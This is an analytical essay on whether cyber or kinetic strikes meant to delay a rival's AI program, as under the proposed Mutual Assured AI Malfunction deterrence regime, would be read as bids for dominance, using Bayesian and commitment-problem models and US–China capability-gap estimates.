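# Why strikes meant only to slow AI progress may be read as bids for dominance

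## Proposals to slow a rival's AI program by force

Some strategists expect that states will one day attack a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program to slow it down, and a few of them think governments should prepare to do so. The attack could be a cyberattack or a kinetic attack, meaning one that physically destroys things. An attack meant only to slow the rival is a delaying strike. The attacking state is the striker, and its rival is the target. Most of the literature dates from 2025 or later and focuses on the United States and China, which lead in AI development. Both also have nuclear weapons, so any attack by one on the other would be serious.

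Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them at nearly all. Strategists worry more about superintelligence because a state that alone had it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could stop that state from getting its way.

### Why data centers are the target

Developers need a lot of computing both to train AI models and to run them. In training, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of data, often for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model means using those numbers to answer a question or write a program. A single answer takes little computing, but serving millions of users, or running large numbers of AI agents that do research around the clock, also takes a great many chips. Compute means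 the chips, data centers and power that both jobs require, and the same data center can often do either.

Compute matters so much because, for at least a decade, developers have improved their systems by feeding them more data and computing power, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The most advanced projects now need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so big and hot that they are hard to put underground, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A rival can therefore find these data centers and bomb them.

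In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon-owned data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign, so the attack shows that data centers are vulnerable but gives very little evidence about whether a state would hit one to slow AI research.

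### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They described a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They claimed that this regime already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage, so the great powers live under the threat whether or not anyone has announced it.

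The name MAIM, short for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

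The argument begins with the power a state would gain from sole access to superintelligence. It could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The most likely route to sole access is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Once machines did all of that research, a modest lead could grow very quickly. The same process might produce a system that its makers could not control, which would alarm even their allies. Rivals could not rely on a promise of good behavior. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not be reassured to hear that the United States meant to use its superintelligence peacefully. Rivals also have the means to stop such a project, since the hardware is exposed, security at most AI companies is poor and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. On this argument,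 a state that is frightened enough and able to act will act, so a state thinking of racing ahead should expect rivals to intervene and should therefore hold back.

The proposal sets out a ladder of escalation. It starts with espionage, by which states monitor each other's AI projects, and moves through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, and kinetic attacks on data centers to broader hostilities that extend beyond the AI program. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that kinetic attack is supposed to be a last resort. They add that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of bombardment alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

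Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss the escalation ladder openly, set up ways to verify what each side is doing, and avoid fortifying their data centers in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A small early attack would then serve partly as a message and leave time to negotiate before any state launches a larger one.

### Would states really do it?

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that it should, and reduces the prediction to three premises. He describes China striking the United States, but says the roles could be reversed or Russia could take China's place.

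1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. (About 70%.)
2. If so, China will attack American AI development to prevent this. (About 60%.) Delaney counts this premise as true only if the attacks delay the American program by at least six months.
3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. (About 60%.)

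Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly 25%. They are one author's judgments, not based on a data set or model, and some readers who replied to the essay gave much higher or lower numbers. One put the first premise at 90%, and for the second gave 95% to low-level sabotage but only 20% to direct strikes. Another thought 70% was far too high for the first premise because China's leaders would find the whole idea outlandish.

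The doubts about the first premise are partly technical. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not give a state high confidence that it could disarm a nuclear power whose forces are well deployed. If he is right, a decisive strategic advantage may be out of reach, at least against China or the United States. But Karl Mueller, in the same volume, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Chinese leaders who expected to be disarmed would have the same reason to strike even if they were wrong.

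On the second premise, Delaney expects a state to take large risks to protect its sovereignty but also to fear retaliation, and he sees no clear line that would trigger an attack if crossed. On the third, he relies mainly on public opinion in the United States, where people do not rank global dominance among their priorities and would presumably rank avoiding nuclear war very high. Hawks might still prevail, or the attacks might fail if development could continue in hardened or scattered sites.

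Delaney presents 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But his second premise already includes the six-month delay, so his first two figures alone put the chance of such a delay at about 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance of a delay that the target then accepts. The remaining 17% covers cases in which China attacks, the American program loses six months or more, and the United States does not back down.

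Much of the dispute has been about whether governments will think far enough ahead to consider drastic action against a rival's AI project. Delaney, in earlier work with Peter Wildeford, and David Abecassis separately, had objected that they may not. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, even when little is at stake, so nobody needs a theory of superintelligence to begin. They added that many analysts in the American security establishment already understand the stakes, so it is prudent to assume that their Chinese counterparts do too. This has some support in Washington, where the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the government run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China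 from developing AGI.

This reply gives good reason to expect espionage and prepared cyberattacks, which agencies can manage as part of their ordinary work. It is less convincing about bombing a nuclear power's data centers, because heads of government make that decision and do not automatically share their analysts' understanding. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's outwardly harmless activity, but they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly might frighten leaders just as badly.

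### Three reasons to strike

The strikes discussed so far have one motive, fear of a rival's dominance. Mueller's definition of preventive attack, as given in Kreps and colleagues, is broader. It covers a state's use of force, or associated means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. At least three aims fit this definition.

A state may strike to delay everyone's AI progress, including its own, perhaps because it believes that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence and that the world needs more time. This aim is the closest to what MAIM's defenders hope for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in an ordinary race a central goal is to slow the adversary.

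The striker may instead be behind and want to close the gap while the leader spends time on repairs and defenses. But a lagging state has other options. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to follow fast, letting American companies do the expensive early work and using espionage to get the results, in which case wrecking their data centers would be counterproductive.

Finally, the striker may be ahead and want to stay ahead permanently. Mueller also mentions the possibility that a state that had already developed AGI might attack to preserve its advantage over competitors.

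Only the first of these aims fully fits a promise that the striker wants only delay. A state that is catching up may be content with parity, or may decide once it draws level that it wants to lead. The strike could do the same damage to the data center in all three cases.

### Assurance and the commitment problem

A target deciding whether to give in needs to know what it will get for doing so. Scholars of coercion use the term "assurance" for a promise to leave the target alone if it complies. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, explained the idea to Harvard's Belfer Center with an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling: anyone who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot a person who stops. Similarly, suppose a landlord threatens to evict a tenant over unpaid rent. If the tenant suspects that the landlord has already found a buyer for the flat and will evict her anyway,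 she may as well keep her money, even though she believes the threat. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs believable restraint as well as believable punishment.

The striker's assurance about what it will do afterwards matters more than usual when the target is an AI program. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, objected to MAIM that a state that halts its own AI development loses about as much as one whose rivals wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a state determined to race toward less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. That may well be true, but it does not give the target a reason to stop. If the target loses its program either way, its reason to stop has to come from what happens afterwards, and it can rely only on the striker's assurance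 about that.

The striker's promise faces a commitment problem. Even if the promise is sincere today, the striker may not keep it, because it will later gain by breaking it. A homeowner who pays a builder the whole fee in advance faces a small version of this problem. The builder fully intends to finish by June, but in May someone offers him a better job, and he already has the money. If the homeowner had held back the last payment, the builder would have more to lose by leaving. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) lists such changes to future payoffs among the ways to make a commitment credible, along with giving up some of one's own freedom of action. Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) treats coercive assurance as this kind of commitment problem.

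It is hard to see who could hold a state to its promises once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney argues that the United States, as the leading developer, could promise now never to use such an advantage to overthrow the Chinese government, but ordinary international pressure would no longer bind it once it had one. He suggests building the prohibition into the AI systems themselves as a partial remedy, but doubts that Washington would accept such a constraint. He also notes that crushing China might not be worth it even for a state that could do it, so the United States may be less tempted to break the promise than its power would suggest.

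The same difficulty faces a striker. Suppose a government wants only a few years' delay and has no wish to dominate anyone. It attacks its rival's data centers, then asks the rival to stop building and trust that nothing worse will follow. If the rival agrees, the balance of power may shift in the striker's favor, which may change the striker's reasons for keeping its word. Can the striker convince its rival that it wants only delay?

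## What a target can infer from a strike

The target cannot directly observe what the striker's leaders intend, so it has to judge from what they destroyed, what they announced, and what it thought of them before the attack. A simple model that combines these suggests that a target might retaliate even if it thinks the striker is probably sincere.

### Two kinds of striker

Suppose the striker is one of two kinds of state. A delay-seeker wants only to slow AI development, while a dominance-seeker wants to get ahead and stay there. A state that strikes to catch up could be either, depending on what it would do after catching up. Both kinds would hit the same data centers, so the state that was struck can't tell from the choice of target which kind attacked it.

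Before the strike, the target thinks there is a 20% chance its rival seeks dominance. It also thinks the chance of a strike is 60% if the rival seeks dominance and 20% if it seeks only delay. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Now imagine 100 rivals that fit this description. Twenty seek dominance, and 12 of those strike. Eighty seek delay, and 16 of those strike. That makes 28 strikes, of which 12 come from dominance-seekers. A target that has just suffered a strike should therefore put the chance that it faces a dominance-seeker at 12 in 28, or about 43%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

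P(dominance | strike) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

The target's suspicion that the striker seeks dominance has more than doubled, although the striker is still more likely than not to want only delay. The rise comes entirely from the assumption that an actor seeking dominance is three times as likely to strike as one that wants only delay. If the two probabilities were 6% and 2%, strikes would be ten times rarer, but each one would still raise suspicion to 43%.

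The striker will presumably announce that its aims are limited. If delay-seekers and dominance-seekers would always do so, the target learns nothing from the announcement and its suspicion stays at 43%. Even if one dominance-seeker in ten stayed silent, hearing the announcement would lower suspicion only to 40%. Silence would raise it to 100%, because in this example every delay-seeker makes the announcement.

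In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that threats of retaliation may do little to deter a state that expects its attack to stay hidden. But a state that keeps its sabotage covert can't tell the target that it only meant to slow AI progress. If the target later traces the sabotage, it will know that the attacker hid its role, and any explanation the attacker then gives will sound like an excuse.

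### When the target retaliates

Whether 43% is high enough to act on depends on the stakes. Suppose the target would lose 100 if it let the attacker dominate it and 30 if it retaliated, and that retaliation would certainly prevent the larger loss. If the target holds back, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that the attacker seeks dominance. Retaliating is therefore the better choice whenever that probability is above 30%.

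Before the strike, the target's expected loss was 20, so accepting a loss of 30 to avoid it made no sense. A single strike raises the expected loss to 43, which makes the loss of 30 worth accepting. The target accepts it knowing that it is probably punishing a state that meant what it said, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

The result is fragile, though. Each row of this table changes one number and leaves the others alone.

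| Change | Suspicion after the strike | Expected loss if the target holds back | Expected loss if it retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 43 | 30 |
| Suspicion before the strike is 10% | 25% | 25 | 30 |
| A delay-seeker strikes with a probability of 40% | 27% | 27 | 30 |
| Unresisted dominance costs 60 | 43% | 26 | 30 |
| Retaliation costs 45 | 43% | 43 | 45 |
| Retaliation works only half the time | 43% | 43 | 51 |

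The target retaliates only in the first row. The tipping points are a prior suspicion of 12.5%, a 35% chance that a delay-seeker strikes, a loss from dominance of 70, a loss from retaliating of about 43, and a 70% chance that retaliation works.

The loss of 100 is open to serious dispute. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would give a state only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and America's huge military advantage hasn't stopped North Korea's weapons program. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can still win. If he is right, China or the United States might lose well under 70 by leaving a rival's dominance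 unresisted, and the target should hold back.

The model, however, uses the loss that the target's leaders expect, and they may not know Fearon's argument. Mueller advises a state that leads the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI while its rival is nervous about it. He doubts that the American government could do much to prevent such overselling, because AI companies are heard more widely and have good reasons to promote the technology to investors. Each exaggerated claim gives Chinese leaders a reason to expect a larger loss.

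Between nuclear powers, much of the danger in retaliating is that the conflict could escalate. Suppose the figure of 30 leaves out nuclear war, which the target regards as only three times as bad as unresisted dominance. If retaliating adds a 5% chance of nuclear war, the expected harm rises from 30 to 45, and the target holds back. A leader who thought nuclear war much worse than that would hold back at a much smaller risk. The risk of escalation is probably the best reason to doubt that a single strike would bring full-scale retaliation, though the target could still choose a smaller, less risky response.

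The remaining assumption is that a dominance-seeker is three times as likely to strike as a delay-seeker. This is plausible, because war with a nuclear power is a lot to risk for a few years' delay, and a dominance-seeker expects to gain much more. But the opposite is also possible. A state that is confident of winning the race may see no reason to start a fight, while a state that is terrified of uncontrollable superintelligence may accept almost any risk to delay it. If the probabilities were reversed, with a 20% chance that a dominance-seeker would strike and a 60% chance that a delay-seeker would, a strike would lower the target's suspicion that its rival seeks dominance from 20% to about 8%. But the target would have to believe that its rival's leaders really were terrified. A target that regards superintelligence as science fiction won't find this motive very plausible and will look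 for another.

### A sincere striker may still change its mind

We have assumed so far that the striker's motive is fixed and that the target can't see it. Even if the target could see it, a second problem would remain, which the theory of why wars happen distinguishes from the first.

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war, the two countries could divide what they are disputing roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the destruction. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach such a deal. The first is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't,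 and has an incentive to misrepresent them. The second is that at least one state can't credibly promise to keep a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and puts more weight on the second.

The two-striker model is about hidden information, namely the striker's motives. To isolate the commitment problem, suppose the target learns for certain that the striker wants only delay. If the target also thinks there is a 35% chance that the same leaders, or their successors, would later use their new advantage to dominate, its expected loss from holding back is 35, so it retaliates even though it knows the striker is sincere.

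The target also has to consider both risks together. Let p be the probability that the striker seeks dominance now, and r the probability that a striker who sincerely wants only delay would later seek dominance. The target's total risk is then p + (1 − p)r. With p at 43% and r at 25%, the total is 57%. If the striker then produces excellent evidence of its good intentions and p falls to 10%, the total is still 32.5%, just above the 30% at which the target retaliates.

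Fearon argues that preventive war between rational states comes from this inability to commit, not from the growth of a rival's power in itself. A declining state could live with a rising one if it could trust the riser's promise to behave well later. Powell (2006) finds that the kinds of commitment problem Fearon describes are closely related, and that the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive war and preemptive attack. He also warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all if it means only that states have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. An explanation needs to identify what specifically makes a particular promise unreliable.

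A delaying strike gives the target reason for distrust because it shifts power toward the striker. The striker is also in a poor position to ask the target to trust its assurances about future power, since it attacked rather than rely on the target's.

Better evidence about motives therefore can't solve the whole problem. The target also needs reason to think that breaking the promise later would still be against the striker's interests. Mueller notes that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment, but only if they believe they could hurt it badly enough to matter. A target that keeps a secure nuclear force already has some of this protection, which should lower r. It would have less if it expected the striker's AI to find a way around that force.

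### What a useful signal must do

If announcements carry so little information, the striker has to do something more convincing. A manufacturer of reliable refrigerators faces a similar difficulty, because the makers of unreliable ones also advertise theirs as reliable. It can offer a ten-year guarantee, which costs it very little because few of its refrigerators will break down. The same guarantee would ruin a competitor whose refrigerators constantly break down. Customers can learn something from the guarantee because it costs the bad manufacturer more than the good one.

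In the same way, a striker's signal is useful only if a dominance-seeker would lose more by sending it than a delay-seeker would. Suppose that winning the target's trust is worth 20 to either kind of striker, because it avoids retaliation. If each would lose 15 by making a gesture, both will make it and the target learns nothing. If the delay-seeker would lose 15 and the dominance-seeker 40, only the delay-seeker will make it, so the target can infer that a striker who makes the gesture wants only delay.

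Trust is probably worth more to an attacker seeking dominance than to one that only wants to slow AI progress, because a trusting target won't resist and the dominance-seeker may get everything it wanted. If trust is worth 60 to the dominance-seeker, it will accept a loss of 40 to gain it. The difference in losses between the two kinds of attacker has to exceed the extra value of a successful deception, which is harder to achieve when the prize from dominance is bigger.

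An imperfect signal can still change the target's decision. Suppose the target initially sees a 43% chance that the striker seeks dominance, and that 80% of delay-seekers would send a particular signal, compared with 40% of dominance-seekers. Seeing the signal lowers that chance to 27%, which is low enough for the target to hold back. From the same starting point, a signal has this effect if a dominance-seeker is less than about 57% as likely as a delay-seeker to send it. This calculation covers only present motives, and the requirement would be stricter if it included the chance that a sincere striker later changes its mind.

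Many humane or moderate gestures don't help a target tell whether a striker wants dominance or only wants to slow AI progress. Warning a data center's staff to leave before an attack would save lives, but both kinds of striker could do it about as easily. A striker could send a more promising signal by giving up something that only a dominance-seeker badly wants, most obviously by halting its own AI development.

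Even a good signal may work slowly. Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues that reputations are hard to change, because foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or action that fits what they already suspect. He expects actions to outweigh words when the two conflict, but doubts that restraint by a state racing for AGI would improve impressions of it very much. He is writing about how a state might discourage attacks on itself, and a state that has just attacked another would start from a worse position.

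### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

The United States and China have not bombed each other's data centers, so there is no direct test of how either would interpret such a strike. But in the late summer of 2026, an American think tank published a proposal and Chinese media responded to it. The exchange provides some evidence of how suspicion works, though it is weaker than it first appears.

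On 27 August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes asks what each country might do if AGI were imminent or already existed. If China were ahead, he suggests, the United States could try to sabotage Chinese AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He calls his final option, kinetic attack, the most dangerous (quoted in TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). He formally recommends an exercise rather than an attack.

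Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, partly because states already accept them to some extent as normal behavior below the threshold of war, as the Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* (Dir.bg) explains. The two-striker model offers some support for this view. If cyberattacks are so routine that 90% of dominance-seekers and 70% of delay-seekers would carry one out, an attack raises the target's suspicion that the attacker seeks dominance from 20% to only 24%, and the target doesn't retaliate. Bombing, however, would cross a major threshold that the two countries have never crossed, as Stokes writes, and a target can't dismiss it as routine behavior between rivals.

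The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, responded with an editorial that called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It treated the report as evidence that American efforts to contain China's technology had moved from a contest over rules to fantasies of force, and blamed a "tech-hegemony mindset". The editorial also stressed CNAS's closeness to the American government. Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, co-founded CNAS. The newspaper warned that some of the report's ideas could enter official policy.

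In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), a second Chinese outlet, 观察者网 (Guancha), reported a different criticism, that the proposal was utterly reckless because it used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure and would push technological competition toward open war. A state can be reckless without wanting to dominate anyone, so this criticism implies less about American motives than the editorial does.

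The Global Times editorial doesn't show that China would read any delaying strike as a bid for hegemony, because Stokes wasn't proposing a delaying strike in the sense used here. He worried that China would reach AGI first, and the United States could try to prevent that while still building AGI as soon as it can. He also recommends that Washington keep American technology from helping China's AI development, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. A state that wanted everyone to slow down would have no obvious use for stolen AGI. The Global Times was therefore right to see an attempt to keep China behind, whatever one thinks of its language. The editorial does leave out that Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI.

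The editorial is also poor evidence of what the Chinese government believes. It quotes no Chinese official and announces no decision. A party newspaper would almost certainly condemn a proposal to bomb China whether or not China's leaders thought the motive was dominance, so the condemnation reveals very little about their view. An official statement about the conditions under which China would retaliate would be more informative. So would a change in how China protects its data centers, because that costs money.

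The suspicion extends beyond Chinese state media. TechRadar, a technology website with no stake in defending Beijing, asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers if it couldn't trust the United States with AGI. The article is flippant in places, but the question is fair, and Stokes's argument for considering strikes seems to apply to China as well as the United States.

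One detail of the exchange does illustrate Mueller's warning about established suspicions. At an online event the week after publication, Stokes talked about helping policymakers to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications". He was comparing AGI to nuclear weapons, which an earlier generation of officials had to learn about in technical detail before they could make sensible policy. The Global Times quoted the same words as a frank admission that policy impact had been the purpose from the start. If a remark about studying the science can be presented as a confession, a target will not readily believe a striker who says it wants only delay.

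Chinese readers can also draw on other American documents, such as one in which Anthropic, a leading American AI company, argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Anthropic adds that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety, but an analyst in Beijing may well focus more on the words "lock in". Someone who starts from material like this could easily put the prior chance of an American bid for dominance above the 20% assumed here. In the model, a prior above 30% would already meet the threshold for retaliation before the first strike took place.

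## When a delay becomes a lasting lead

How much a target loses in a strike depends on what happens after the repairs. It may stay six months behind, which most states could tolerate. But if AI helps to build better AI, the leading state may pull further ahead every month, and a striker that wanted only a delay could end up dominant.

### What six months is worth

Suppose two states have equally capable AI until a strike returns one of them to where it was six months earlier. Both then carry on as before.

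In the simplest model, capability doubles every four months (an illustrative figure). A six-month delay is one and a half doublings, so the striker's AI is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the target's. A year later it is still about 2.8 times as capable, because both sides keep doubling at the same rate.

Now suppose that AI improves faster as it becomes more capable. A simple formula with this property is

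C(t) = 1 / (T − t)

Here C is capability, t is the number of months since the strike, and T is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. The percentage growth rate is proportional to capability, so it doubles whenever capability doubles. If T is 12 for the striker, its capability doubles in the first six months, again in the next three, and again in the next month and a half. The target follows the same curve six months late, so its T is 18, and the ratio of the striker's capability to the target's is (18 − t) / (12 − t).

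The table compares these models with one in which each month adds the same amount of capability, so growth slows in percentage terms. In that model, the striker starts with 12 months' worth of capability and the target with six. Each figure is the striker's capability divided by the target's.

| Months after the strike | Steady doubling | Accelerating growth | Fixed monthly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
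| 0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 1.35 |

The target is six months behind in every cell of the table. With steady doubling the gap stays the same, and with fixed monthly gains it slowly becomes negligible. With accelerating growth the gap starts out smaller than in the other two models, then grows very rapidly. A target that waited to see how bad the damage was could therefore badly underestimate it in the first few months.

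If a strike freezes the target's program for six months without setting it back, the figures are the same from the sixth month on.

### The acceleration can't last

The accelerating formula has to fail before month 12, because nothing real becomes infinite. How long the acceleration lasts depends on what runs out first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests several candidates, including human researchers, data, and the compute needed for experiments and training.

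They expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than with others, which would produce growth spurts that later stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut total compute to 55% of the original amount. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total would only halve.

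If the growth spurt stalls, the striker's lead is temporary. Suppose capability hits a ceiling at the level the striker reaches in month nine. The striker is then three times as capable as the target, but the target catches up in month 15. If capability instead settles into doubling every four months, the ratio between them eventually returns to 2.8. For the lead to become permanent, either the acceleration has to last longer or the striker has to do something irreversible during its few months ahead.

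### Capability scores don't measure power

The ratios also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In December 2025 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, which put the American model 5% ahead. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the same gap a factor of about 1,700. Neither number has a clear relation to military strength, such as how many ships the United States could sink.

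Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model trails US rivals by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark (81.1 to 83.4), down from 15% earlier in 2026. But models that get most of a test right will have similar scores even if one is much better at problems harder than any in the test.

It is safer to measure the gap by how many months the follower takes to match what the leader could already do. This avoids the problem of scale, but it does not show what a state could achieve with a few months' head start.

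### A strike for parity can overshoot

If the striker was behind the target before the strike, rather than level with it, the delay first has to cancel the target's lead. A state that is four months behind and delays the leader by six months ends up two months ahead. It may have wanted only parity, but the target sees a rival that attacked it and took the lead.

Getting this right would require a good estimate of the gap, and estimates for the United States and China vary a lot. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. That lag is measured from public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports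 that the gap could grow to nine months as American companies and the government make it harder to copy models and buy chips. Epoch AI's separate four-month figure for 2026 compares models anyone can download with models that companies keep closed, regardless of nationality.

The next table shows how a Chinese strike on the United States would change each of these gaps if China continued at its old pace.

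| American lead before the strike | After a six-month delay | After a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China leads by 2 | China leads by 8 |
| 7 months | United States leads by 1 | China leads by 5 |
| 9 months | United States leads by 3 | China leads by 3 |
| 14 months | United States leads by 8 | United States leads by 2 |

China would have to guess which row applied and land its strike in the right column. It could easily get both wrong, since nobody has measured how long a damaged AI program takes to recover. A planner worried about doing too little would aim for a longer delay, which makes overshooting more likely.

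The overshoot would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because Chinese developers owe part of their speed to following the Americans. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt techniques that American companies have already tested, and buy datasets once they become cheap. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap.

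ChinaTalk is writing about a voluntary American slowdown, but a strike would also leave China with less to copy. Models already released would remain useful until China caught up with them, and after that it would have to make new advances on its own. Suppose it then moves at half its old speed. If it starts four months behind, it spends the first four months of a six-month delay catching up and gains only one month in the remaining two, so it still ends up ahead, but by one month instead of two.

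A strike by the leader widens the gap from the start, so it can't overshoot parity. If the United States delayed China by six months, a seven-month lead would become 13 months, close to the widest gap Epoch AI has recorded. With steady four-month doublings, the ratio between the two sides would rise from 3.4 to 9.5. The American government would find it very hard to describe that result as merely a delay.

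### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The accelerating model depends on the research feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much faster researchers would find improvements if their existing algorithms were 1% more efficient, with no extra staff or chips. Growth would accelerate by itself if discoveries came more than 1% faster, and fade if the increase were smaller. Steady exponential growth requires exactly 1%, which would be a coincidence. AI progress has been fairly steady so far, but only while companies have kept adding people and chips, so it is a poor guide to what will happen if AI takes over the research.

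The companies' own figures suggest that AI is already a great help. Cunningham and colleagues collect several from 2026:

- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude, the company's AI, made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. For Claude models released in 2025, the figure was 50%.
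- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures directly measures faster AI progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending, and the share it started from may have been tiny. People are also bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high.

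In their model, the loop can sustain itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return on research effort, which they set at 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms, which is about 6.5 when capability is the exponential of the ECI. The third is the response of research to better AI, which must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive.

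Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity grew by about 9% per point. Growth of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. In a separate survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Even a doubling over the same 16 points is only about 4% per point.

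The paper concludes that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, which seems right, but the margin is narrow. One estimate it cites has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below Anthropic's 9%. On the other hand, research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's figure suggests, and that would raise the threshold. Research also probably responds more to better AI than it used to. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because those early models were of little use for research.

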